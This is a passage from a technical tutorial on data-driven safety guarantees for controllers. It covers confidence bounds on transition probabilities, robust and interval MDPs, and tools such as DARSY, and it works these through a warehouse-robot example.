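The two approaches differ more as the number of successors grows. With ten successors, separate intervals that keep each probability within 0.02 of its true value still allow a total variation error of 0.1. Using them to guarantee 0.02 for the whole distribution would take about 209,000 samples per state, compared with 13,273 for the Weissman bound. Separate intervals are better for bounding each probability individually, as in an interval MDP, because for a given number of samples their width grows only with the square root of $\ln k$, while the Weissman distance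 grows roughly with the square root of $k$. Meggendorfer and colleagues choose separate intervals for this reason.

They also note that knowing the model's structure reduces the number of samples needed. A state with one possible successor needs no data, and a state with two needs only one interval because the second probability is 1 minus the first. If an engineer could prove that the robot never fails directly from Normal, that state would have two possible successors and need only 5,478 samples. In their experiments, using the model's structure together with better intervals reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

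### Looking at the data more than once

These calculations assume that the analyst fixes $N$ in advance. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the guarantee no longer holds if the analyst collects some data, computes the bound, and collects more when the bound is too high. It reports this mistake in most published methods that alternate between sampling and verification. A 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at any one fixed sample size, but here the data determine when the analyst stops. Someone who recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every sample would eventually get one that excludes the true value, because of random fluctuations.

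The simplest fix is to plan the checks and use the union bound again. If the robot's operator allows for ten checks and divides the 5% equally among them, the requirement rises from 6,851 to 9,730 samples per state. If the number of checks is unlimited, each can use a smaller share of the 5% than the one before, as long as the shares total no more than 5%.

A confidence sequence is more efficient. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with the stated confidence, so the analyst can stop at any time for any reason. The union bound treats every check as a new experiment, whereas a confidence sequence takes advantage of the overlap between the data at successive checks. In the best sequences, the width after $n$ samples is proportional to

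$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Checking continuously adds the term $\ln\ln n$, which is only 2.6 after a million samples. Kueffner and colleagues report that their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method, partly because it also samples mainly from the states that matter for the result.

### Transitions that never occur in the data

No run in the robot's data goes straight from Normal to Failed, so the estimated probability is 0, but the true probability may not be. The Weissman bound allows for this if $k$ counts every possible successor, including those absent from the data. When Failed is counted among Normal's three successors, a distance of 0.02 allows an unseen failure probability of up to 0.02.

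A direct calculation gives a much smaller upper limit. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of never seeing the transition in $N$ visits is $(1-p)^N$. For 6,851 visits, this chance is 5% when $p = 0.00044$, so with 95% confidence the probability of a direct failure is below 0.00044. The limit is roughly $3/N$, so it shrinks with more data but never reaches zero, because a transition with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly be missing from any realistic data set.

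To set the probability to zero, the analyst needs knowledge from elsewhere. An engineer may know from the design which transitions are possible. Otherwise, the analyst may be able to assume that any possible transition has at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$. If $p_{\min} = 0.001$, the number of samples needed to see a given possible transition with 95% confidence is

$$N \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

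If the transition has still not occurred after that many visits, the analyst can rule it out with 95% confidence. Ruling out 10,000 candidate transitions at once with the same overall confidence takes about 12,200 visits to each state, by the union bound.

Another test needs no list of candidates. If the lower confidence limits of the successors already seen add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is below $p_{\min}$, which is too little for another successor. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe this test, although the threshold in their text is $p_{\min}$, which is far too low to rule out another successor.

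Abstraction makes a minimum transition probability harder to justify. Suppose that every possible transition between concrete states has a probability of at least 0.001. An abstract state may still contain a concrete state that accounts for one in 10,000 visits to the abstract state and fails half the time. If no other concrete state in it can fail, the abstract transition to Failed has a probability of 0.00005, well below 0.001. The assumed minimum therefore has to hold for the abstract transition probabilities under the policy that collects the data.

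### Why zero matters without a time limit

Over a fixed number of steps, or with discounting, missing a transition of tiny probability changes the value only slightly. Without a time limit or discounting, it can change the value from 1 to 0, as in Kueffner and colleagues' example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any positive probability and 0 if it has none, and these cases cannot be distinguished by any finite series of tails. They conclude that if the possible transitions are unknown and there is no minimum transition probability, guarantees about eventually reaching a state are impossible in general.

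Probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantees become possible when a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities is known. The algorithm in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) needs no other knowledge of the transitions and often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. Earlier methods with similar guarantees would have taken longer than the age of the universe on systems with a handful of states.

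The same issue affects confidence intervals that include zero. Suppose a robot searches for its charging dock and finds it at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.1. For any value in this range, the robot eventually finds the dock with probability 1. If the lower limit is 0 instead of 0.001, the worst case is a robot that never finds the dock, so the guaranteed probability drops from 1 to 0. The guaranteed discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$ only falls from 0.009 to 0.

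*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* calls an interval model stable if every transition probability has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of zero. All the MDPs that a stable model allows have the same possible transitions, so whether an event is certain or impossible has the same answer as in any ordinary MDP with those transitions. In an unstable model, some transitions can be removed in the worst case, so checking long-run properties becomes a game against an opponent who can remove them.

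The choice of interval can determine whether the lower limit on a transition probability is 0 or positive. After two failures in 20 visits, Hoeffding's interval for the robot's failure probability includes 0, although the observed failures show that the probability is positive. The Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 0.012, and its lower limit is positive for any transition observed at least once.

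### Dependent samples under abstraction

All the bounds so far treat the next states observed after visits to a given state as independent draws from one distribution. Even without abstraction, this is not quite true of a single long run, because a return to a state gives information about where the system went after the previous visit. Starre cites a proof by Strehl and Littman that the usual bounds still hold in that case. The proof requires every visit to a concrete state to have the same next-state distribution. Visits to an abstract state can start from different concrete states, whose distributions may differ, so the proof no longer applies.

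Starre gives a small counterexample. Concrete states 1 and 2 form the abstract state A, while B and C contain one concrete state each. The transition probabilities are:

| From | To B | To C | To state 1 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 (in A) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 (in A) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system starts in state 1, and an observer sees only A, B and C. The first move from A leads to B with probability 0.6. If it does, the system returns to state 1, and the second move from A also leads to B with probability 0.6. The probability that both moves lead to B is therefore $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$.

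The second move leads to B with overall probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If the two moves were independent, both would lead to B with probability $0.6 \times 0.52 = 0.312$ (the thesis has 0.321, an error that does not affect the argument). The actual probability is 0.36, so the samples are dependent, because the first outcome determines which concrete state the system is in at its next visit to A.

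Dependence can be much stronger than this. Suppose the robot spends each day either near its charger, where a warning leads to failure with probability 0.02, or at the far end of the warehouse, where the probability is 0.18. A thousand warnings from one day would give an estimate close to 0.02 or 0.18, far from the average of 0.1. An interval computed as if the samples were independent draws with probability 0.1 would almost certainly not contain that average.

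#### The martingale repair

Starre's solution is to change what the estimate has to be close to. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the concrete states from which the system actually left $\bar s$. The new target is the average of their true probabilities,

$$\bar P_X(\bar s' \mid \bar s) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(\bar s' \mid x_i).$$

At the $i$-th visit to an abstract state, the error is 1 if the system moves to $\bar s'$ and 0 if it doesn't, minus the true probability $\Pr(\bar s' \mid x_i)$. The expected error is zero whatever happened at earlier visits. Because the errors are also bounded, they form a martingale difference sequence. They can depend on one another, but they still tend to cancel because each averages zero given the past.

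The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. Starre applies it to every event, much as in the Weissman bound, and obtains

$$\Pr\big(\|\hat P - \bar P_X\|_1 > \epsilon\big) \le 2^k \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{8} N \epsilon^2\right).$$

For the robot, this requires 28,842 samples per state, 4.2 times as many as before. Most of the increase is avoidable. The proof uses only the fact that each term lies between $-2$ and 2, a range of length 4. Given the past, the term can vary only over a range of length 2, so a sharper standard form of the inequality restores the exponent $-N\epsilon^2/2$. An earlier paper by Starre and colleagues states a sample size with the smaller constant, although its proof derives the larger one.

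The result holds under three conditions. The real system must be Markov in its concrete states, with transition probabilities that do not change over time. The number of visits $N$ must be fixed in advance. The abstraction must also be fixed before the data are collected, which rules out an encoder trained on the same transitions. The policy can change during data collection, even in response to the data already collected.

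The repair cannot make the target $\bar P_X$ representative, because $\bar P_X$ depends on which concrete states the system visited. Another run or another policy would have a different target. To apply the simulation lemma, the analyst must add the distance between this average and each concrete state's transition probabilities. The two kinds of warning are 0.16 apart in total variation, so the one-step error could be as high as $0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, even the tight formula then gives an allowance of 0.62. Covering every concrete state in a group, including those never visited, requires a further assumption about how the unvisited states relate to the sampled ones.

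#### Independent samples from a simulator

A simulator that can start in any concrete state avoids the dependence between samples. In Starre's procedure, the analyst picks one concrete state from each abstract state as a prototype and draws all of that abstract state's samples from it. These samples are independent and have the same distribution, so the Weissman bound applies directly. A union bound then covers all pairs of abstract states and actions. For the robot, this again takes 6,851 samples per state.

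The prototype method precisely estimates the transition probabilities from one concrete state but provides no information about the others. If the prototype for Warning is beside the charger, the learned failure probability will be close to 0.02, and conditions at the far end of the warehouse will not affect it. An analyst who wants the average over the policy's normal operation can restart the simulator for every sample, run the policy for a randomly chosen time and record one transition. This gives independent samples from a fixed distribution, but each sample requires a whole run. In both cases the confidence level applies to the simulator's probabilities, and any difference between the simulator and the real robot adds to the error.

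## Worst-case values over a set of possible models

The simulation lemma reduces the transition data to one number, the largest one-step error. An analyst can instead keep every transition distribution that the data and assumptions do not rule out, and compute the policy's worst-case value over all of them.

### Robust and interval models

For each abstract state $\bar s$ and action $a$, a robust MDP has a set $\mathcal P(\bar s, a)$ of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one. In an interval MDP, the set contains every distribution that keeps each successor's probability between a lower and an upper limit. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a game in which the policy picks an action and an imaginary adversary then picks a distribution from the set. The adversary may choose differently each time the system returns to an abstract state, because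 the system may be in a different concrete state each time.

The calculation is simplest if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that rectangularity lets analysts adapt the fixed-point algorithms for ordinary MDPs. Without rectangularity, the adversary has to coordinate its choices across all states, and finding the worst value of even a fixed policy is NP-hard in general.

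Take a policy that acts on abstract states. Its robust failure value $W$ equals 1 in failure states and elsewhere satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

$$W(\bar s) = \gamma \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar s) \max_{\mu \in \mathcal P(\bar s, a)} \sum_{\bar s'} \mu(\bar s')\, W(\bar s').$$

This is the ordinary equation for the failure value with a maximum over $\mu$ added. For a probability of success, the worst case is the lowest value, so a minimum replaces the maximum. With the policy fixed, only the adversary makes decisions, so Grand-Clément treats policy evaluation itself as an MDP.

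Repeated updates solve the equation, as they did for the bisimulation metric. If the updates start from 0 outside the failure states, the values rise towards the solution, so stopping early understates the risk. If they start from 1 everywhere, the values fall towards the solution, and every round gives a valid upper bound.

### Finding the worst distribution

Each update has to find the distribution that maximizes the expected failure value. For intervals, sorting is enough:

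1. Sort the successors by failure value, highest first.
2. Give every successor its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in the sorted order, filling each successor to its upper limit before moving to the next.

No other distribution within the intervals gives a higher expected failure value, because switching to it would mean moving some probability from a successor with a higher failure value to one with a lower value.

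Suppose each of the robot's transition probabilities from Warning may differ from its estimate by up to 0.02. The ranges are then 0.78 to 0.82 for Normal, 0.08 to 0.12 for Warning and 0.08 to 0.12 for Failed. The lower limits add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06 to assign. The worst case adds 0.04 to Failed first, because it has the highest value, and this brings it to its limit of 0.12. The remaining 0.02 goes to Warning, which ends at 0.10, and Normal stays at 0.78.

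The rule for a total variation set is even simpler. The adversary takes probability from the successors with the lowest failure values, up to the radius, and gives it all to the successor with the highest value. With a radius of 0.02, it moves 0.02 from Normal to Failed, which gives the same distribution as before. The two sets coincide when there are three successors, but with more successors the intervals allow more distributions.

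### Why the worst case bounds the true value

An argument similar to the earlier one for interval models, which covered failure within a fixed number of steps, works for discounted failure and any uncertainty set. Assume that for every concrete state $s$ that has not failed and every action $a$, the true distribution over abstract states lies in $\mathcal P(\phi(s), a)$. Then the true failure value satisfies $V(s) \le W(\phi(s))$ at every concrete state.

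To prove this, let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which $V(s)$ exceeds $W(\phi(s))$ anywhere, and suppose that $\Delta$ is positive. In failure states both values are 1. In any other state,

$$V(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')] \;\le\; \gamma\,\mathbb E[W(\phi(s'))] + \gamma\Delta \;\le\; W(\phi(s)) + \gamma\Delta.$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of $\Delta$. The second holds because the adversary could have chosen the true distribution, and $W(\phi(s))$ uses the worst distribution the adversary could choose. So $V(s)$ exceeds $W(\phi(s))$ by at most $\gamma\Delta$ at every state. Therefore $\Delta \le \gamma\Delta$, which is impossible for a positive $\Delta$ when $\gamma < 1$.

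The proof requires only that the set contain the true distributions. An analyst can therefore enlarge a set that is hard to compute with, for example by replacing a non-rectangular set with a rectangular one that contains it, and the bound remains valid.

If the data give 95% confidence that all the sets contain the true distributions, the bound also holds with 95% confidence. Nazeri and Soudjani point out that when the sets do contain the true distributions, the bound holds for every abstract policy at once. A designer can therefore use the same data to choose a policy and to certify it without lowering the confidence level.

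### The robot's worst case

With a total variation radius of 0.02, the adversary moves 0.02 from Normal to Failed in both states. The robust values at $\gamma = 0.9$ satisfy

$$W_N = 0.9\,(0.93\,W_N + 0.05\,W_W + 0.02),$$
$$W_W = 0.9\,(0.78\,W_N + 0.10\,W_W + 0.12),$$

and the solution is $W_N \approx 0.182$ and $W_W \approx 0.259$. The lemma gave the looser bound of 0.22 from Normal, and even the tight formula gave 0.19. No valid method could go below 0.182 with this set, because one of the chains in it has exactly that failure value.

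#### Knowing that a transition is impossible

Most of the increase from 0.041 to 0.182 comes from the direct transition from Normal to Failed, which nobody has observed. The learned chain gives this transition probability zero, but the radius allows it with probability 0.02 at every step, and the robot spends most of its time in Normal.

Suppose an engineer can show from the design that the robot always passes through Warning before it fails. The adversary can then move the 0.02 only from Normal to Warning, so

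$$W_N = 0.9\,(0.93\,W_N + 0.07\,W_W).$$

The equation for Warning is unchanged, and the worst failure value from Normal falls to 0.065. The misplaced probability raises this value far less because Warning has a failure value of 0.169 in this model, while Failed has a value of 1. The simulation lemma cannot use the engineer's knowledge because its allowance depends only on the size of the error and the range of values, so the allowance stays at 0.18.

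The advantage is larger still for the probability of failing within a fixed number of steps:

| Steps | Learned chain | Simulation bound | Worst case | Worst case without direct failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.229 | 0.865 | 0.722 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.408 | Above 1 | 0.923 | 0.580 |

The worst case never exceeds 1, because it is the failure probability of an actual chain.

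The 95% confidence level assumes that the engineer's claim is correct. If the claim is wrong and the robot fails directly from Normal with probability 0.02, its true failure value can be as high as 0.182, nearly three times the bound of 0.065.

#### Choosing a better-shaped set

Data can provide much of the same benefit. The total variation radius of 0.02 came from 6,851 samples per state, and it allows the same error for a transition that never occurred in those samples as for any other. Clopper-Pearson intervals are much narrower for rare events. Suppose the analyst computes these intervals from the same number of samples, with observed proportions equal to those in the learned chain, and divides the 5% chance of error equally among both ends of all six intervals. The probability of failing directly from Normal is then at most 0.0008, and the worst failure value from Normal is 0.056.

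An operator who tolerates a failure value of 0.1 could accept the policy on this evidence without the engineer's help. The simulation lemma would have required about 65,000 samples per state.

#### The price of rectangularity

A rectangular set can combine errors that never occur together. Suppose the robot has one of two batteries, and nobody knows which. One has a sensitive gauge, so the robot enters Warning with probability 0.07 per step but fails from there with probability 0.08. The other has a slow gauge, and these probabilities are 0.03 and 0.12. With either battery, the robot stays in Warning with probability 0.1.

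The failure value from Normal is 0.045 with the sensitive gauge and 0.030 with the slow one. A rectangular set lets the adversary combine the frequent warnings of one battery with the dangerous warnings of the other, which gives 0.065. This bound is valid, but neither battery has both frequent and dangerous warnings.

### Covering every state in a region

In a continuous system, a region contains infinitely many concrete states, and the containment proof requires the ranges to cover all of them, but samples come from only some. Researchers account for the unsampled states by making various assumptions, such as a Lipschitz bound. Given this bound, an observed transition limits where the other states in the region could have gone under the same noise.

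Gaussian process regression fits a function to noisy observations and attaches an error margin to its prediction at each point. If the margins hold over a whole region, the analyst can enlarge the predicted successors by the margin and compute transition ranges from the result. Nazeri and Soudjani note that the guarantee depends on assumptions about the unknown function, the noise and the regression model. The margins also depend on the settings of the kernel, which describes how strongly nearby points resemble each other. Valid margins are hard to obtain when those settings are unknown.

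Conditional mean embeddings estimate the whole next-state distribution instead of a single next state. A kernel converts each distribution into an average of features, and regression estimates how this average changes with the current state. The uncertainty set is a ball around the estimate. Choosing its radius requires assuming a limit on how complicated the true relationship can be, because the data alone cannot establish one.

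Sometimes engineers know the equations of motion except for the values of a few parameters. If a drone's payload weighs between 1.0 and 1.2 kg, an analyst can compute the possible successor states for every mass in that range. A rectangular set would let the adversary choose a different mass at every step, although the mass stays constant during the flight. The bound is therefore valid but pessimistic, in the same way as the bound for the two batteries.

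### Learning the ranges from noisy transitions

Several earlier methods needed either direct samples of the noise or observations of the system without noise. Engineers who don't know the dynamics can rarely get either. The method of Nazeri and colleagues needs only Lipschitz bounds for the state and the input, and recorded transitions, each with a state, an input and the next state. It also assumes that the noise is independent across steps and has the same distribution at each step.

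The central idea is to reuse the unknown noise in each recorded transition. Suppose the system went from $x$ to $x^+$ under input $u$. Had it started from another state in the same region, with a representative input $\bar u$ and the same noise, its next state would have been within

$$L_U\,\lvert u - \bar u\rvert + L_X \max_{\hat x}\, \lvert x - \hat x\rvert$$

of $x^+$, where $\hat x$ ranges over the region. Nobody has to know what the noise was.

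For example, suppose a robot on a track starts at 2.4 metres, in the region from 2 to 3 metres, and lands at 3.4 metres. The farthest point of the region is 0.6 metres from the start, so with $L_X = 0.5$ and $u = \bar u$, the radius is 0.3 metres. With the same noise, the robot would have landed between 3.1 and 3.7 metres from any state in the region. That whole interval lies in the region from 3 to 4 metres, so the sample counts towards both the lower and the upper limit for that region. If the robot had landed at 3.1 metres, the interval would have run from 2.8 to 3.4 metres, and the sample would have counted towards the upper limits of two regions and the lower limit of neither.

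Clopper-Pearson intervals are used to turn the counts into bounds on the transition probability. Suppose that, of 1,000 samples, 700 produce intervals that lie entirely inside a target region and 900 produce intervals that touch it. The 95% range for the transition probability is then about 0.67 to 0.92. Unlimited data would only narrow this range to 0.70 to 0.90, because the rest of the width comes from the size of the starting region.

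#### The full procedure

Nazeri and colleagues use this idea to build a model and a controller together:

1. Divide the state space into regions, with one extra absorbing region for everything outside.
2. For each pair of regions, create an abstract action "go to that region" if a large enough share of the recorded transitions went there. The threshold in their experiment was 5%.
3. Divide each region into smaller cells, called voxels. For each voxel and each representative input, compute the transition ranges from the counts.
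4. In each voxel, assign to every abstract action the input with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching its target.
5. Combine the voxels by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each transition.
6. Run robust dynamic programming on the resulting interval MDP to find the policy with the best worst-case value.

Voxels make the ranges narrower because each sample has to cover a smaller area. They also let the controller use different inputs in different parts of a region without adding abstract states.

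The experiment simulated a car that had to reach a parking area without entering unsafe areas. Noise affected the car's speed and steering as well as its position. The data set had 200 million transitions, and the abstraction had 144 states, 827 actions and 8,199 transitions. Building the abstraction took 72 minutes, and finding the best policy took less than a second. The guarantee was worthless with one voxel per region but useful with four, and the main experiment used nine.

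The claimed 95% confidence needs a correction. Nazeri and colleagues give each interval a 0.05/10,000 chance of error, because the final model has fewer than 10,000 transitions. But the same data determined which input each voxel uses. An input can be chosen because its estimates happen to be too favourable, so the union bound should also cover the intervals of the rejected inputs. With 121 inputs, nine voxels per region and 145 possible successors, there are about 23 million intervals. The width of each interval depends on this number only through a logarithm, so the correction would widen the intervals only moderately.

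### Distributions that the real system cannot produce

Interval models can be pessimistic even when every limit is as tight as possible, because separate limits ignore how the probabilities depend on one another and so allow extra distributions. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) calls these distributions spurious and gives an example with six regions in a row. The noise falls into one of five equally likely parts. Part 1 takes the system to region 1 or 2, part 2 to region 2 or 3, and so on up to part 5, which takes it to region 5 or 6.

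No part of the noise leads to a single region with certainty, so every lower limit is 0. The upper limits are 0.2 for the two outer regions, which only one part can reach, and 0.4 for the other four. The adversary may therefore choose probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for regions 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for the rest. The real system cannot have these probabilities, because part 5 always leads to region 5 or 6.

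Suppose regions 1 to 3 are dangerous. Only the first three parts of the noise can lead there, so the true probability is at most 0.6. The interval model allows 1. Richer uncertainty sets rule out some or all of the spurious distributions:

| Uncertainty set | Highest probability of entering regions 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Intervals for single regions | 1.0 |
| Intervals for single regions and for the blocks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 0.8 |
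| Intervals for single regions and for all five neighbouring pairs | 0.8 |
| Set-valued transitions | 0.6 |

The blocks improve the bound because regions 5 and 6 must now have a combined probability of at least 0.2. The overlapping pairs exclude further distributions, such as 0.4 in region 2, 0.4 in region 3 and 0.2 in region 6, but they don't improve this particular bound. They also make the worst case harder to find, because sorting no longer works and each update requires solving a linear program.

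A set-valued model keeps the link between noise and outcome. Each part of the noise has its known probability, and the adversary chooses only where in the reachable set the system lands. If $q_c$ is the set of regions that part $c$ of the noise can reach, the worst expected value is

$$\sum_c \Pr(c)\, \max_{\bar s' \in q_c} W(\bar s').$$

This needs neither sorting nor linear programming. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for given regions and noise parts, every distribution in the set-valued model is also in the interval model, whichever clusters of regions the interval model uses. Their construction assumes that the analyst knows the noise distribution and can compute which regions each noise part reaches. If the noise distribution were unknown, the probabilities of the parts would need confidence limits.

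### DARSY

DARSY is a Python tool that automates these steps for systems with unknown dynamics. It needs a Lipschitz bound and a simulator that can restart from any state. The user describes the task in a temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "avoid the unsafe area until you reach the goal". The tool builds an interval model, finds a policy and reports a lower bound on the policy's probability of success. Users can add limits for blocks of regions, as in the second row of the table above.

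Every region that never appears among the sampled successors still has a small positive upper limit on its transition probability, and these limits add up. Suppose a model has a million intervals and a joint confidence of 99.9%. After 10,000 samples, the upper limit for an unseen successor is about 0.002. If 100 such successors are failure regions, the adversary can give them a combined probability of up to 0.2, provided the lower limits on other successors leave room. A single limit on the combined probability of all 100 regions would be about 0.002.

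Badings and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling twice. A small first batch shows roughly where the system goes from each region. The tool then computes intervals from a second batch, but only for regions in that area. It sends all other outcomes to a single absorbing state that counts as failure. The result is still valid, because counting an unexplored outcome as failure can only lower the guaranteed probability of success. The second batch must be independent of the first, since the first determined which intervals to compute.

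The tests of the tool covered 13 tasks with up to four state dimensions and about 250,000 abstract states. The guarantees held with 99.9% confidence. Each policy also ran 1,000 times in simulation, and the last column gives the share of successful runs.

| Task | Samples per state and action | Guaranteed success, intervals | Guaranteed success, with blocks | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
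| Mountain car | 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 1.000 |
| Mountain car | 10,000 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 1.000 |
| Mountain car | 100,000 | 0.974 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise | 100,000 | 0.622 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| Temperature control, safety | 100,000 | 0.548 | 0.800 | 0.993 |

In the mountain car task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to build enough momentum to climb a hill. Reaching the top takes many steps, so small errors in the ranges accumulate, and more samples improve the guarantee greatly. The policy succeeded in every simulated run even when the guarantee was only 0.055, so the guarantee was low because of a lack of data rather than a bad policy.

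Blocks made little difference on most tasks. They sometimes lowered the guarantee slightly, because the overall confidence level must also cover the extra limits. But when the temperature controller had to reach a target range, blocks raised the guarantee from 0 with intervals alone to 0.738, using 100,000 samples per state and action. The largest model, for a four-dimensional temperature task, had more than 430 million transitions and took 83 minutes to build with blocks and the same number of samples.

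#### Safety without a time limit

The positive upper limits cause a worse problem over an unlimited time, because the adversary can send the system to a failure region with some tiny probability at every step, making eventual failure certain. Nazeri and Soudjani prove that for models of this kind, the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is 0 for every controller, however much data the analyst collects. This is true even if the real system would almost certainly stay safe.

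The remedy is again to use outside knowledge that some transitions are impossible. A limit on the size of the noise is enough, even if the noise distribution is unknown.

### Factored models

An ordinary interval model needs a range for every pair of regions under every action. With $\kappa$ cells along each of $n$ state axes there are $\kappa^n$ regions, so the number of ranges grows quickly with $n$. Nazeri and Soudjani instead learn a separate set of ranges for each axis. For every recorded transition, they use a Lipschitz bound for each coordinate to build a box that contains the successors of all states in the starting region. They then project the boxes onto each axis and count, for each cell, how many projections touch it and how many lie inside it.

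With $n$ axes and $\kappa$ cells along each, the model needs only $n\kappa$ ranges for each starting region and action, instead of $\kappa^n$. For four axes with 30 cells each, that is 120 instead of 810,000. The measured reduction is smaller because both programs leave out transitions that cannot occur in the model.

The method requires the noise in each coordinate to be independent of the noise in the others. Without independence, a factored model can understate the danger. Suppose a gust pushes a drone one cell north and one cell east at the same time with probability 0.5, and otherwise leaves it in place. The probability of moving along each axis is 0.5, so multiplying the two gives the north-east cell a probability of 0.25. If that cell is a cliff face, the model understates the chance of a crash by half. Nazeri and Soudjani prove that widening the ranges for each axis can never make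 such a model contain the true joint distribution.

They compared their method with the flat interval method of Nazeri and colleagues, using the same number of samples and 95% confidence:

| System | Dimensions | Samples per state and action | Guaranteed success, flat | Guaranteed success, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,000 | 35.0% | 49.4% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 25,000 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
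| Unicycle | 3 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 26.8% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 5,000 | 56.3% | 76.0% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 25,000 | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 4 | 25,000 | Out of memory | 86.8% |

The largest gap, 26.7 percentage points for the unicycle with 1,000 samples, is slightly above the 25 points in the paper's summary. The advantage shrinks with more data. Memory use fell from 6.2 GB to 0.4 GB for the unicycle, and from 80 GB to 3.4 GB for the planar robot.

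With fewer ranges, each can have a larger share of the allowed chance of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, this saves only about 23% of the samples for the unicycle, which is too little to explain the jump from 0.1% to 26.8%. Most of the gain probably comes from the product form. The adversary has to choose a distribution for each axis separately, so it can no longer spread small amounts of probability over thousands of joint regions.

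### Evaluating a policy that already exists

Most of these methods synthesise a policy by searching for the actions with the best worst-case value, then deploy it. A policy from reinforcement learning already exists and the task is to bound its risk, so the equations use the policy's own action instead of searching for the best one. This also requires fewer samples. DARSY's model of a steered vehicle has 40 possible inputs in each region, but a policy that uses one input per region needs samples for only that input.

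The difficulty is again that a neural network's output can vary within a region, whereas a synthesised controller applies a fixed input throughout each region or voxel. If the network chooses a continuous input $\pi(x)$, the radius around each recorded successor has to include this change:

$$L_X \max_{\hat x}\,\lvert x - \hat x\rvert + L_U \max_{\hat x}\,\lvert \pi(x) - \pi(\hat x)\rvert.$$

Suppose $L_X = 1$, $L_U = 0.2$, and every state in the region is within 0.1 metres of the sample. If the network's command varies by up to 0.3 within the region, the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.16 metres. The limit of 0.3 has to hold for every state in the region. Where the network switches abruptly from braking to accelerating, the analyst should split the region along the switch.

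For a network that chooses randomly among a few actions, the analyst can combine learned transition ranges with limits on the action probabilities, such as those that Bacci and Parker compute. The adversary then makes two choices. For each action it finds the worst next-state distribution by sorting, and it then sorts the actions by the resulting values and gives as much probability as possible to the worst. Suppose the network brakes with probability 0.7 to 0.9 and otherwise accelerates, and the worst expected failure values are 0.05 after braking and 0.40 after accelerating. The worst combination is

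$$0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.155.$$

The containment proof still applies because, at every concrete state, the adversary can choose both the network's action probabilities and the true transition probabilities.

An already trained policy is also likely to get a looser bound than a synthesised one, because synthesis favours actions whose outcomes the model can predict well, while training takes no account of where the analyst later draws the regions or collects the data. A high worst-case value may therefore result more from the model's imprecision than from the policy's behaviour.

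Computing the best case as well helps to tell these apart, and DARSY can do this for its own policies by reversing the adversary's choices. For the robot with a total variation radius of 0.02, the lowest possible failure value from Normal is 0.020, so the true value lies between 0.020 and 0.182. An operator who tolerates 0.2 can accept the policy, and one who tolerates 0.01 can reject it, both with 95% confidence. At a tolerance of 0.1, these bounds are inconclusive, and the operator needs more data, smaller regions or a better-shaped uncertainty set.

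## Conditions for the guarantee and checks that do not need them

A bound computed from data applies to the deployed robot only if five conditions hold. These conditions concern the robot and its records, so they cannot be verified from the formulas for the allowance or the worst case.

### Five shared conditions

The deployed system must be the one that produced the data. Suppose engineers recorded the robot on a rough concrete floor, but the customer's warehouse has a polished floor on which it brakes less well. More recordings from the concrete floor would not reveal the problem. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, call it a "trivial assumption" that runs sampled in training represent those in deployment, although their introduction lists differences between the two as an obstacle to safety.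 If engineers can bound the difference, they can enlarge the uncertainty set to include it. For example, if the warehouse's transition probabilities are within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the test floor's, the radius grows from 0.02 to 0.03, and the robot's worst-case failure value from Normal rises from 0.182 to 0.238.

The transition probabilities must also stay constant over time. If worn brakes raise the chance of failure in the Warning state from 0.1 to 0.2 and lower the chance of returning to Normal by 0.1, the failure value from Normal rises from 0.041 to 0.078. Dated records can reveal such a change. For example, if there were 20 failures in the first 200 warnings and 40 in the last 200, constant probabilities would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But no data set can rule out drift after its last entry. The operator can repeat the certification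 with recent data, or widen the ranges by the most that the probabilities could change before the next check. Adding brake wear to the state also works if the probabilities are constant for a given amount of wear.

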